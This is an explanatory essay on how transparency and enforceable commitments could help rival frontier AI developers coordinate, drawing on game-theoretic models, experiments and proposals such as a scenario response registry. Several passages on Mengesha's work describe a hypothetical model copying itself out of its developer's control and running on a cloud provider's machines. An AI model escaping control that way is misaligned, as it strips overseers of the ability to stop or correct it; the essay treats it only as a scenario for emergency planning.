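# Transparency and legal commitment as ways to help competing AI developers coordinate

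## What are disclosure and legal commitment each supposed to achieve among rival AI developers?

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train AI models at or near the highest current capability. They compete for customers, investors and researchers, and a company that delays a model to test it for longer gives its rivals time to overtake it. Each may therefore race even if it would prefer to be cautious, because it cannot count on the others to be cautious too. Researchers and the companies themselves have proposed transparency and legal commitment as remedies. Transparency means that developers disclose how capable their models are, what has gone wrong with them and what they would do in an emergency. Developers commit legally when they make promises that a court, a regulator or a contract partner can enforce, or that they would lose something of value by breaking.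 Transparency mainly changes what a company expects its rivals to do, while enforcement changes what the company itself stands to gain or lose.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then at OpenAI, described responsible AI development as a collective action problem in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). Companies would be better off if all of them took care, but each has an incentive to cut corners. In most industries, customers, liability suits and regulators push firms to make safe products. They doubted that these pressures are enough in AI, partly because buyers cannot judge how safe a complex model is and partly because sellers may not have to pay for harm to people who never bought the product. Their argument assumes that being first gives a company at least a moderate advantage, but they concede that there may be none, since later companies can use the first one's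 research and enter a market they understand better.

Company heads have also said they prefer joint caution. When an interviewer at Davos in January 2026 asked Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause on bigger models if every other large company were willing, he answered "I think so", according to New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026). In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for "pacing", or holding capability development to a speed that safety work can match. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest laboratories all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. As Huamani and Chan (2026) pointed out in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, the companies could in theory have slowed down at any time, but competition, planned stock-market listings and a White House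 anxious to stay ahead of China all discouraged it. Such statements require no sacrifice and make the speaker look responsible, so they are weak evidence of what a company would do if its rivals stopped.

### Four kinds of disclosure, three degrees of obligation

"Transparency" covers several things that a developer might reveal, and a rival can do something different with each.

Most discussions of disclosure start with capabilities. A developer can publish how strong its models are, including those only its own staff use. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find that hidden internal capabilities make a mutual slowdown harder to sustain, because a firm can build a lead during the detection lag, the time between its private advance and when its rivals can see it.

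A developer can also publish a response plan, which states what actions it will take in response to which triggers and how it will make the decision. A trigger is an event or a measurement, such as a test showing that a model can help to build a biological weapon. The action is often a contingent response, a costly step such as a pause in training that the company takes only if the trigger occurs. The closest existing document is the safety framework, a developer's own policy on dangerous capabilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that the frameworks it studied shared three elements: capability thresholds, promises to test models against them, and tighter security and deployment safeguards as a model approaches them.

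Incident reports describe events that caused harm or a loss of control, as well as near misses. According to *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024), their main use is to let other developers revise their own safety levels and emergency plans based on what happened elsewhere. These reports may convince a company that the danger is real without convincing it that any other developer will stop.

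A developer needs evidence that its rivals are doing what they promised. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed embedded evaluators, who are independent assessors with continuing, employee-like access inside a developer. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place in banks, and considers them the key step in verifying any promise to slow down. Just Security's summary of the International AI Safety Report described a field with no credible way to check claims about capabilities, training runs or safety measures.

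Any of these disclosures may be voluntary or required by law. A law can also require certain conduct. A proposal by Hassabis in July 2026 would begin with voluntary disclosure and later add a binding condition on deployment. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), developers would at first voluntarily share new models with an industry-funded body for testing, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. The tests might stay the same throughout, but failing them would block deployment only in the second stage.

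A law that requires companies to disclose information but not to act on it falls between those two stages. A company that files an alarming risk assessment and continues training has complied with such a law. Amodei's later proposals for legislation combine both kinds of duty. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* lists mandatory risk assessments and embedded evaluators, which produce information, alongside a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help to build its successor, which restricts conduct regardless of the findings. The proposals also include a government power to block unsafe models. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, favours limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Such a limit would need to apply to every developer at once, or the companies that kept to it would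 fall behind.

Companies sometimes make promises about their conduct that no law requires. Under the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, six companies agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal monitoring team by 31 December 2026, and to aim for a first compliance review by an independent board committee by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). To a rival, such a promise is about as useful as a published response plan, because it reveals an intention that nobody can enforce. But a company can bind itself without a statute by signing a contract or depositing money that it loses if it breaks its word.

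In Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios report, Amodei says, "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, calls the plan regulatory capture in the same report, because large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs and makers of small custom models cannot. His objection applies to compulsory audits and risk assessments as much as to speed limits, and even a duty only to disclose would impose some costs.

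### A two-firm example

Suppose two equally strong developers each choose between restraint and racing without knowing the other's choice. The payoff numbers cover everything a developer cares about, including profit, reputation and its own losses in a disaster.

| The firm's own payoff | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Firm restrains | 4 | 0 |
| Firm races | 3 | 2 |

Let p be the firm's estimate of the probability that its rival restrains. On average, restraint then yields 4p and racing yields 3p + 2(1 − p) = p + 2, so restraint is at least as good as racing when p is at least 2/3. Whether both firms expect restraint or both expect a race, neither gains by doing the opposite. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt.

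Credible information can be enough here. If evidence raises a firm's estimate of the chance of rival restraint from one half to three quarters, restraint becomes the better choice without any law changing the payoffs. The evidence has to be credible because a firm that intends to race also has a reason to announce restraint, since it earns 3 if its rival holds back and only 2 if its rival races. Economists call an announcement "cheap talk" when neither making it nor breaking it changes a firm's payoffs.

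Askell and colleagues list five conditions that favour cooperation, and each corresponds to part of the example. High trust means a high p. A large shared gain corresponds to the payoff when both developers show restraint (4). Low exposure means that restraining alone (0) is not much worse than racing together (2). A small advantage from exploiting the other's restraint keeps the payoff for doing so (3) below the 4. A large shared loss from mutual racing lowers the 2.

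Now suppose the payoff from racing alone is 5 instead of 3, perhaps because a sole leader could lock in most customers. The expected payoff from racing is then 5p + 2(1 − p), or 3p + 2, which exceeds the 4p from restraint for every possible p. A firm therefore does better by racing whatever it believes about its rival. Even if it is certain the rival will show restraint, it gets 5 by racing and 4 by holding back. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both firms race and get 2 although both would prefer the 4 from mutual restraint.

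A penalty on racing can make restraint the better choice. If a firm that races loses an amount f, restraint is better whenever p, the probability it assigns to its rival restraining, is greater than 2 − f. A penalty above 2 therefore makes restraint the best choice whatever the rival does. With a penalty between 1 and 2, restraint is best only if the firm thinks its rival is likely enough to restrain. If the penalty is 1.5, for example, the firm must put that probability above one half. A penalty in this range turns the dilemma back into an assurance game, in which information matters again.

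Information also helps enforcement by exposing more offences. If inspectors can impose a fine of 4 on only one offence in four, the fine costs a racing firm 1 on average, which is not enough to deter it. If evaluators inside the company caught three offences in four, the same fine would cost 3 on average, and restraint would be the firm's best choice in every case.

### Which payoffs fit AI developers?

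Researchers disagree about which kind of game the companies are playing, and the disagreement mostly comes down to how they model disaster.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a full pause to maximum speed. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate g, a fraction of that maximum. Once the more advanced firm's capability exceeds the safety level, both firms face a risk of a disaster that permanently ends their profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's, where α is larger than β. Profits therefore grow at α − β if both firms race and at g(α − β) if both keep pace with safety. The effective hazard is a single number that summarises the disaster risk of a race. If the firms start at the safety level, both keeping pace with safety is worth at least as much as both racing only when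 this hazard is at least (1 − g)(α − β), the profit growth they give up by not racing.

That condition makes mutual restraint attractive to the pair but does not guarantee that each firm will stick to it. Fudenberg and Koh find that at low hazard, racing is an equilibrium, and firms that start level with each other and with safety cannot sustain permanent joint pacing, at least when their strategies depend only on current positions. At intermediate hazard, racing and pacing are both equilibria, as when racing alone yields 3 in the example. At high hazard, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not. Faster safety progress and more patient firms also favour pacing. The model leaves out any concern a firm might have for losses beyond its own profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that such concern would make pacing easier.

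In other models, developers are more tempted to neglect safety. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), unsafe development wins every round. It gives a player 2.4 rather than 1 if the opponent is safe, and 2 rather than 0.6 if the opponent is unsafe. Safety can be the better choice only over the whole race. Two players who are always safe can expect a total of 59, and two who are always unsafe can expect 68 multiplied by their chance of escaping disaster, so joint safety is better once the accumulated risk exceeds 9/68, about 13 per cent. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the contest between rival economies as a prisoner's dilemma. Each side values its own capability minus some multiple of the other's, and any side that pauses alone loses ground. The formula contains no term for a disaster that both would suffer, which largely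 explains the result.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which also concerns states, takes the opposite view. It describes the race to superintelligence as a "trust dilemma", another name for the assurance game, and argues that a race is so dangerous for everyone that even far from perfect verification could support cooperation. The example partly supports this. When racing alone is worth 3, cutting the value of mutual racing from 2 to 0.5 lowers the required probability from 2/3 to 1/3, but when racing alone is worth 5, the same cut has no effect.

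Much therefore depends on whether a company that breaks away expects to suffer from the disaster it risks. In Fudenberg and Koh's model it does, because the danger follows the leading firm. A company that doubts this will value a lone lead at 5, while one that believes it will value the lead less. Incident reports may matter more than their modest contents suggest, because evidence of real danger can change how a company values the race, whereas plans and proof of conduct change only what it expects of others. Nobody has measured these payoffs for actual companies, and two competitors may well see them differently.

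### Mengesha's argument for transparency

In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) bases the case for disclosure on what happens after prevention fails, rather than on the temptation to race. He grants that safety frameworks have clear internal triggers, such as Anthropic's AI Safety Levels and OpenAI's High and Critical categories, and that the versions he cites, from 2023 to 2025, contain firm promises to withhold a model that lacks the required safeguards. But even prevention that works 99 per cent of the time would let some failures through, and each framework covers only one company's models and deals with one category of hazard at a time.

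Mengesha's examples fall between the categories. A cyberattack might disable a research laboratory's biosafety procedures. A model might copy itself out of its developer's control but then fail to improve itself, leaving everyone unsure how serious the situation was. Mengesha finds no explicit triggers or response protocols for such cases. Companies, cloud providers and government agencies would have their most important conversations for the first time during the crisis, or act without knowing how the others reason. They lack coordination capacity, the ability of separate organisations to respond in ways that fit together because each knows what the others will do. Anthropic's policy does include one rule about competitors, which allows the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer crosses a capability threshold without them.

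Mengesha argues that the gap exists because preparedness benefits everyone a little but places a heavy burden on whoever slows down or keeps emergency resources on standby, so each organisation waits for the others. He also draws on climate experiments in which groups invest jointly to avoid a catastrophic threshold. When players do not know where the threshold lies or what crossing it would do, investment collapses, even among people who want to cooperate. He attributes this collapse to uncertainty about how others will respond. If he is right, publishing plans would help, but only partly, because companies would still not know where the dangerous threshold is.

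He concludes from this that transparency, without legal commitment, "may be sufficient to substantially increase systemic coordination capacity". He adds that many responses are expensive and that private firms are understandably cautious about committing capital to them in advance. It therefore makes sense to start with exercises that show which responses are possible, which reinforce each other, and which ones an organisation must carry out before another can act.

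Disclosure may be enough when the parties want the same outcome. If an escaped model is running on a cloud provider's machines, the developer and the provider both want it stopped, and they may only need to know who does what. Disclosure may not be enough to secure a pause in training, because a company can know exactly what its rival will do and still find that racing gives it a payoff of 5.

### The Scenario Response Registry

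Mengesha proposes a registry of response plans under a public authority. An independent panel with rotating members would first write scenarios for technical, socio-economic and security failures, and combinations of them, describing the harm each might cause. Developers, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would then file their plans in a standard form that specifies a trigger, the action they would take if it occurs, and the resources they would use.

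In the hypothetical case of the escaped model, a developer might state in its filing that it will cancel the model's credentials and halt related training within a day. A cloud provider might state that it will close suspicious accounts as soon as the developer notifies it. The registry's staff would compare the filings and find that the developer never undertook to send that notice. They would point out such gaps, along with duplicated effort, and suggest improvements. Drills and real incidents would then be used to revise the library. The scenarios could be published widely, while the plans stayed with the authority and the organisations concerned.

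Good plans would earn rewards, and Mengesha mentions lenient treatment by regulators, access to public computing resources and eligibility for government contracts. Scores would also influence how intensively auditors examine a company and how much capital it must hold. Companies would post bonds or take out insurance, and a company that failed to act when its declared trigger occurred would forfeit the money.

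These features take the registry well beyond voluntary disclosure. He writes of requiring organisations to state their responses, so filing is an obligation, and a forfeitable bond is a binding commitment. In the example, a bond worth 1.5 would have the same effect as a penalty of 1.5. One of his main precedents, the International Health Regulations, also obliges states to report outbreaks within set times. Success for the complete registry would therefore be weak evidence that transparency alone is enough. The stripped-down version that he considers viable would be a fairer test. It consists of a set of scenarios, willing participants, a reviewing body and regular tabletop exercises. Dated filings in a common format would at least make a broken promise visible, but experiments on announced plans are needed to settle whether visibility restrains anyone without a penalty.

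He concedes many weaknesses. The scenarios may be too narrow to catch new dangers or too broad to prepare for. Triggers set too low produce false alarms that erode credibility, and triggers set too high let harm build up unnoticed. Companies gain bargaining power from ambiguity and will resist rules that take it away. They may try to narrow the list of threats, and officials may try to widen it to extend their own powers. Some companies may file detailed plans they have neither the means nor the intention to carry out, and others may mistake a full registry for real preparation.

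He accepts that nothing guarantees compliance without enforcement, but argues that an imperfect mechanism soon is better than a perfect one later. That holds for drills and shared vocabulary, which do some good even if half the participants are insincere. It is harder to accept for a pause. A company that stops training because it believes a rival's insincere filing ends up in the worst cell of the table, with a payoff of 0, and would have done better if it had never read the plan.

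## Is it enough to announce a plan, or must breaking it carry a penalty?

A company that reads a rival's response plan has to decide whether to believe it. A plan that nobody enforces is what economists call cheap talk, and they have worked out when cheap talk is still informative. Whether an unenforced promise to slow AI development is informative depends on what a company that intends to race would want its rivals to think.

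### When is cheap talk believable?

Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, argue that messages can be useful even if they carry no penalty when untrue, but that talking does not always lead people to the best available outcome. Listeners act on what they believe, and a speaker whose interests are close enough to theirs has no reason to mislead them. In one example, two colleagues want to dine together but have not agreed where. One says which restaurant she is going to, and the other believes her and goes there too.

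Her statement is "self-committing" because, once she expects him to believe it, she wants to do what she said. It is also "self-signaling" because she wants him to believe it only if it is true. If she were going somewhere else, she would not want to send him to the wrong place. When a developer and a cloud provider both want to stop an escaped model, their messages to each other also have both properties.

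Promises of restraint do worse. In Farrell and Rabin's version of the prisoner's dilemma, two partners in a joint project get 7 each if both work hard and 6 each if neither does. If only one works hard, that partner gets 5 and the other gets 8. Each partner does better by slacking whatever the other does, so a promise to work hard fails both tests, and a partner who believed the promise would still slack.

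Assurance games are harder to judge. Farrell and Rabin discuss one from a 1990 essay by the game theorist Robert Aumann, in which two hunters each choose between stag and rabbits. Each gets 9 if both hunt stag and 7 if both hunt rabbits. If they choose differently, the rabbit hunter gets 8 and the stag hunter gets nothing. The promise "I will hunt stag" is self-committing, because a hunter who expects the other to hunt stag gets 9 by keeping it and only 8 by breaking it. Aumann objected that the promise is not self-signaling, because a hunter who plans to hunt rabbits would make it too. She gets 8 if the other hunts stag and 7 if both hunt rabbits, so the listener learns nothing from her promise.

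AI companies face the same difficulty, since a firm set on racing does better in the two-firm assurance game if its rival holds back. In practice, a rival that slowed down would also add less to the risk of a disaster that might hurt both firms. It is hard to think of a racing developer that would want its competitors to race too, so a bare promise of restraint will almost never be self-signaling.

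The problem is milder for warnings about danger. A developer that reports an alarming test result might want its rivals to think the danger is somewhat greater than it is, so that they slow down. Farrell and Rabin describe a similar case, where a job applicant wants an employer to think she is slightly more capable than she is. The employer can't trust a precise claim, because she would inflate any figure, but can trust a vague one if claiming the next category up would exaggerate her ability more than she wants. By the same logic, a developer could credibly call an incident "minor" or "grave" even when nobody would believe its exact estimate of the risk.

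Farrell and Rabin think Aumann's argument has merit but suspect that talk would still help the hunters a good deal. In another of their examples, which is closer to AI development, two firms share a market, and one proposes that both cut output and return to full output if either cheats. If they care enough about future profits, the proposal is self-committing. But a firm that didn't intend to cut output would also make the proposal, because it would earn more until its rival noticed. Competition law nevertheless discourages such talk between rivals, and Farrell and Rabin think that experiments and common sense support the law on this.

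They add in a footnote that the proposal would become self-signaling if a cheat ended up sufficiently worse off than if the firms had never cooperated. A penalty can have that effect. If anyone who promises to hunt stag and then hunts rabbits forfeits more than 1, a deceiver gets less than the 7 she could have had by keeping quiet, so only a sincere hunter would make the promise. In the joint project, a forfeit of the same size would make hard work the best choice for a partner who had promised it, whatever the other partner did.

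### Experiments with promises that bind nobody

Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1992), in *Communication in Coordination Games*, tested how much unenforced messages help. Pairs of people played games with more than one equilibrium, one of which was better for both players. Some pairs played without communicating. In a second group, one player could first send a non-binding message, and in a third, both could.

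The effect of messages depended on the type of game. In one type, where one strategy was less risky than the other, as racing is less risky than restraint in an assurance game, two-way messages always led to the better equilibrium, but one-way messages did not. In the other type, which included a cooperative strategy, one-way messages made the better equilibrium more common, while two-way messages did not always reduce the number of failures.

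A likely reason for the difference in the risky game is that a single message reassures only its recipient. The sender still has to guess whether the other player believed it, and loses heavily if they didn't. When both players promise, each gets some reassurance. For AI companies, this favours exchanging plans over one company stating that it will slow down if others do.

The experiment does not refute Aumann's objection. Charness (1998), in *A Test of Aumann's Conjecture*, describes coordination as very good with two-way messages and partly successful with one-way messages, but notes that the game was not the same as Aumann's. Aumann's objection applies only when a player who plans to play safe gains if the other takes the risk. People in experiments may also be more honest than companies. Farrell and Rabin observe that people lie less than game theory suggests they should, and that in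 a prisoner's dilemma with moderate stakes they often act as if they valued mutual cooperation for its own sake. A company whose investors expect it to win a market may not value cooperation in that way.

The climate experiments that Mengesha draws on test whole groups, whose members must jointly pay enough to avert a catastrophe. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, varied how precisely the players knew the required amount. Theory predicted that groups would succeed if they knew this amount fairly precisely and fail otherwise. Groups facing large uncertainty almost always ended in catastrophe, while those facing little uncertainty did far better.

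A simplified example with invented numbers shows where such a line comes from. Ten players each lose 20 if the group misses its target, and each unit contributed costs the contributor 1. If everyone knows the target is 100 and the group has 99, a player who contributes the last unit spends 1 to avoid losing 20. Now suppose the target is equally likely to be anywhere between 50 and 150. Within that range, one more unit raises the chance of success by only one percentage point, which is worth 0.2 to the contributor and 2 to the group. Nobody contributes and each player loses 20, although contributions of 15 each would have guaranteed success. If the target lies between 95 and 105, one more unit adds ten percentage points, which is worth 2 to the contributor, so contributing makes sense again if the others bring the total close to 95. The dividing line is a range 20 units wide, where one more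 unit is worth exactly the 1 it costs.

In these experiments, groups proposed a collective target and members pledged individual contributions before anyone paid. When the players knew the threshold, proposals, pledges and payments matched closely. When they did not know it, members pledged less than the group had proposed and then paid less than they had pledged, which they could do only because the pledges were not binding.

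Uncertainty about how others will respond, which Mengesha blames for the collapse, does not explain it well. In the invented example with the wide range, a player who knew exactly what the other nine would pay would still keep her money. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, the 2012 paper that preceded this experiment, also found that not knowing the location of the threshold turns the game back into a prisoner's dilemma. *On the Provision of Public Goods* (2015) attributes the collapse in both experiments to the incentive to free-ride. Barrett and Dannenberg report that earlier research found no such effect from uncertainty about the consequences of crossing the threshold, which Mengesha also lists as a cause.

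This matters for AI because nobody knows at what level of capability a catastrophe becomes likely. If the uncertainty is wide, companies would learn each other's intentions from published plans but would still have the same reason to free-ride. Research that narrowed the uncertainty could do more for cooperation than published plans would, because it could make keeping promises in each company's interest again. Until then, the experiments are a reason to prefer some form of penalty.

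### Penalties for those who promised

A penalty could fall on every developer that takes risks, or only on those that promised not to. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) compare the two in a model of an AI race. Two teams compete for a final prize B over an average of W rounds. In each round, taking safety precautions reduces a team's payoff by c and lets it advance at speed 1, while skipping them avoids that reduction and lets it advance at a higher speed, s. The teams also split a smaller benefit b each round in proportion to their speeds. A team that always skips the precautions loses everything with probability p.

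The main results use b = 4, c = 1, s = 1.5, W = 100 and B = 10,000. Their formulas then give these average payoffs per round, with the final prize spread over the race:

| Chance of disaster for an unsafe team | Both safe | Safe against unsafe | Unsafe against safe | Both unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 51 | 0.6 | 121.9 | 61.6 |
| 60% | 51 | 0.6 | 61.0 | 30.8 |
| 90% | 51 | 0.6 | 15.2 | 7.7 |

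At 60 per cent the teams are in a prisoner's dilemma, and each ends up with 30.8 instead of the 51 it would earn if both were safe. At 90 per cent they are in an assurance game in which safety usually prevails. At 20 per cent two unsafe teams earn more than two safe ones, so Han and colleagues treat risk-taking as the better outcome and suppressing it as over-regulation. The problem range, where both teams would be better off safe but do not become safe by themselves, runs from 1 − 1/s to 1 − 1/(3s), or about 33 to 78 per cent.

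To see which behaviour spreads, Han and colleagues simulate a population of 100 players who meet in pairs. Players tend to copy those who earn more, and occasionally try something at random. A pledge to be safe takes effect only if both players make it. Some players never pledge and are either always safe or openly unsafe. Cheats pledge and then skip safety precautions. Loyal signatories and enforcers both keep their word to other signatories and skip precautions when paired with anyone who has refused to pledge, but only enforcers punish a partner who breaks a pledge. Punishment slows both the cheat and the enforcer. In a second version, an outside institution punishes cheats instead.

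Without sanctions, unsafe play takes over throughout the problem range. Sanctions on all risk-taking reduce it. But if punishment is effective and does little harm to the punisher, players become cautious even where the risk is low and caution is a loss in the model. If punishment does the punisher a lot of harm, unsafe play survives in much of the problem range. Sanctioning only broken pledges leads to less caution where the risk is low and less unsafe play in the problem range. Openly unsafe players made no pledge, so they go unpunished and prevail when the risk is low.

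When the risk is higher, enforcers displace openly unsafe players. At a risk of 60 per cent, an enforcer who meets an openly unsafe player also skips the precautions, and both get 30.8, while two enforcers who meet get 51 each. The enforcer therefore never does worse than an outsider it meets, and it benefits whenever it meets another signatory. An unconditional promise of safety would not achieve this, because a player who kept it against an unsafe opponent would get 0.6.

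The sanction still has to slow the cheat substantially. In the effective version, it cuts a cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5 and the enforcer's only from 1 to 0.7. When punishing slows the enforcer by a full unit, the enforcer's speed falls to zero and cheats can persist. Institutional punishment gives similar results, though smaller sanctions have weaker effects in the problem range.

Voluntary pledges might work less well in a real race than in the model, for two reasons. First, a disaster in the model ruins only the team that took the risk, and social welfare consists of the teams' own payoffs. Unsafe development therefore counts as the better outcome up to a one-in-three chance of disaster, a conclusion that few people outside the teams would accept if the disaster could reach them. Second, the players meet in pairs, so an enforcer can develop safely against one opponent and unsafely against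 the next. A company that sells the same AI model in competition with four others cannot do that, and if just one of them refused to pledge, it could be left without a pledge to rely on. Han and colleagues expect similar results in larger races but leave agreements among many players to future work.

### Why a pledge on speed fails in Gan's model

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a November 2026 working paper by the economist Gan, models three AI developers who share a danger, since a catastrophe at any one destroys the value of all three. The developers pass through a "takeoff", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its computing power to use for making models more capable. Safety research gets a fixed 5 per cent and customers get the rest.

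A developer's expected payoff is the probability that no catastrophe occurs, multiplied by a discount for late arrival and by what the developer will be worth if it survives. Every surviving company keeps a basic value, and one also wins a commercial prize. Arriving earlier improves the odds of winning. In the main version, a developer one year ahead of two equal rivals has a 55 per cent chance of winning, compared with one third if all three are level.

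Delay lowers risk by letting safety researchers learn more before each new level of capability, but it also prolongs the time spent with dangerous models. If researchers learned nothing, slowing down would only add risk. Gan defines the value of a month as the net reduction in accumulated hazard from one more month of delay. A value of 1 per cent means that the delay lowers accumulated hazard by 0.01, which, when risks are small, reduces the probability of catastrophe by about one percentage point.

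A racing developer accepts another month of delay only if the month's value is at least Nr + κ(N − 1)π, where N is the number of developers, r is the monthly discount rate, π is the prize share (the prize as a fraction of the industry's total value) and κ is the contest strength (how much a head start matters). Gan sets N = 3, r = 0.25 per cent, π = 0.5 and κ = 0.075, which gives about 8.3 per cent a month. Of this, 0.25 percentage points come from discounting, and another 0.5 arise because each developer counts only a third of the hazard its own speed adds. The remaining 7.5 come from the contest for the prize. A common rule that set one research share for all three would slow them until the value of a month fell to 0.25 per cent, because the rule would reflect the whole hazard and leave everyone's odds of winning unchanged.

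| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They choose separately, but speed does not affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule without a deadline | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

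The common rule cuts the research share more than 800-fold but lengthens the takeoff less than fourfold, because computing power doubles every six months in the model. A slow developer therefore has far more computing power when it reaches each later stage.

These figures describe a scenario and are not estimates. Gan took the 18 months, the 75 per cent and the number of companies from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He assumed that racing developers devote half their computing power to capability research, and chose κ to produce that result. The 8.3 per cent therefore follows from his assumptions and is not based on any company's behaviour. If he starts from a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe, the racing developer's requirement falls to 1.7 per cent a month, and a common rule lowers the risk to 3.8 per cent. If he starts below about 11.8 per cent, the model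 cannot reproduce the assumed half, because discounting and the uncounted hazard alone lead developers to devote more than that to capability research. Surveys that Gan cites put AI researchers' median estimates at 5 to 10 per cent, although those do not assume a takeoff at full speed.

A voluntary pledge to keep to the common pace would fail in the model. At that pace, another month of delay is worth 0.25 per cent, far less than the 8.3 per cent that a racing developer requires. Each developer would gain by speeding up even if it were certain that the others would keep their pledges, so the pledge is not even self-committing in Farrell and Rabin's terms.

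Gan does not model fines, but his formulas imply roughly how large one would have to be. When a developer first departs from the common pace, each month it gains on its rivals raises its expected payoff by about 2.7 per cent. A fine for breaking the pledge would have to be at least that large, or about 27 billion dollars for a one-month lead by a company worth a trillion dollars.

This verdict on pledges depends on the assumption that each developer picks one research share for the entire takeoff, so it cannot slow down for a while, watch its rivals and speed up again if they cheat. Farrell and Rabin's two firms can do that with their output. Fudenberg and Koh's developers can also adjust at every moment, and when the hazard is high they can keep pace with safety without a contract. Gan concedes that strategies that change over time could alter his results.

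One developer's restraint also achieves little. If one of the three cuts its research to 0.06 per cent, the other two slow from 50 to 35 per cent, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent. That is 27 per cent of the reduction from binding all three to the same limit. With three developers, a small act of restraint by one makes the others slow down if the prize is worth more than three times the basic value that each survivor keeps, and speed up if it is worth less.

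Under a pledge that takes effect only when every rival has signed, like the one Han and colleagues study, no company would have to hold back alone. Gan's formulas suggest that developers would have good reason to sign one if it were enforceable. Each developer's expected payoff under the common rule is more than three times its payoff from racing, mainly because it is much more likely to survive. With a 25 per cent risk, the advantage shrinks to about a fifth. A company could therefore sincerely want a contract that it would break if nobody enforced it.

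### Audits without a speed limit, and publishing everything

Gan applies the model to the voluntary controls and audits in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. He concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because each developer can still choose its research share and arriving early is worth as much as before. A law could make the same controls binding and penalize companies that skip an audit, but each company would still set its own speed, and the penalty would give it no reason to slow down.

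Audits might still make development safer. Gan calculates that if every developer had to devote 25 per cent of its computing power to safety instead of 5, the risk would fall from 75 to 53.6 per cent. Developers would undo part of the benefit by raising capability research from 50 per cent of their computing power to 75, which is all they have left. Under a common rule with the same share for safety, the risk would be 4.1 per cent. Similarly, if audits made safety research a quarter more productive, the risk would fall to 63 per cent at an unchanged pace. But greater safety makes speed less dangerous, so developers would speed up and the risk would fall only to 66 per cent.

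The reduction to 53.6 per cent is still larger than one developer achieves by almost stopping its capability research. An accord that led companies to spend five times as much on safety would be worth having even if nobody slowed down. But the accord does not require such spending, and Gan says he cannot judge from his model how well the accord's monitoring will work.

In the model, disclosure does slow the race without any limit on speed if every developer publishes its capability findings as soon as it makes them. All three developers then work from the same knowledge and arrive together, so none can improve its odds of winning by working faster. A developer's research also advances its rivals and increases the danger they create, so it now bears the full hazard of what it adds in proportion to what it gains. Developers choose the same slow pace as under the common rule, with an average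 research share of 0.06 per cent.

Publishing research findings is a much more radical step than publishing a response plan or letting outsiders monitor how a company uses its computers. A rival that reads a plan learns the company's intentions but not its methods. The result also requires complete and immediate publication. If a developer publishes findings late or keeps them private, it gains a head start, and part of the contest returns. Foreign competitors could also read the findings, which the model leaves out.

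Gan presents publication as a benchmark and does not claim it would be self-enforcing. Each developer would like to read its rivals' findings while withholding its own best ones, so a promise to publish everything would need enforcement for much the same reason as a promise to slow down.

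## Does seeing a rival's progress slow a race or speed it up?

A developer that states how capable its models are gives away less than one that publishes its research, because rivals learn where they stand but not how to catch up. Knowing where they stand could lead rivals to speed up or slow down. A company that finds it is only slightly ahead may cut safety work to stay ahead. But a company that can watch its rival continuously may be willing to go slowly, because it would soon notice if the rival sped up. Game theorists have modelled both reactions.

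### A leader with a rival close behind

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability c is drawn at random from between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winning team's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. When µ is small, teams differ little in capability, so a weak team can overtake a strong one by dropping precautions.

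A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e is the teams' enmity. At e = 0 they don't care who succeeds, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad to them as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake it only with a safety level below s − Δ. Overtaking is therefore worth at most s − Δ to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The follower stays behind as long as s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, or equivalently s ≤ Δ/e. The leader wants as much safety as possible without losing the race, so it chooses s = Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ is larger than e.

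A narrow lead is therefore dangerous. At an enmity of 1, a team with a lead of 0.2 chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. With a lead of 0.8, the chance is 20 per cent. Halving the enmity doubles the safety level that a team with a lead of 0.2 chooses, which cuts the risk from 80 to 60 per cent.

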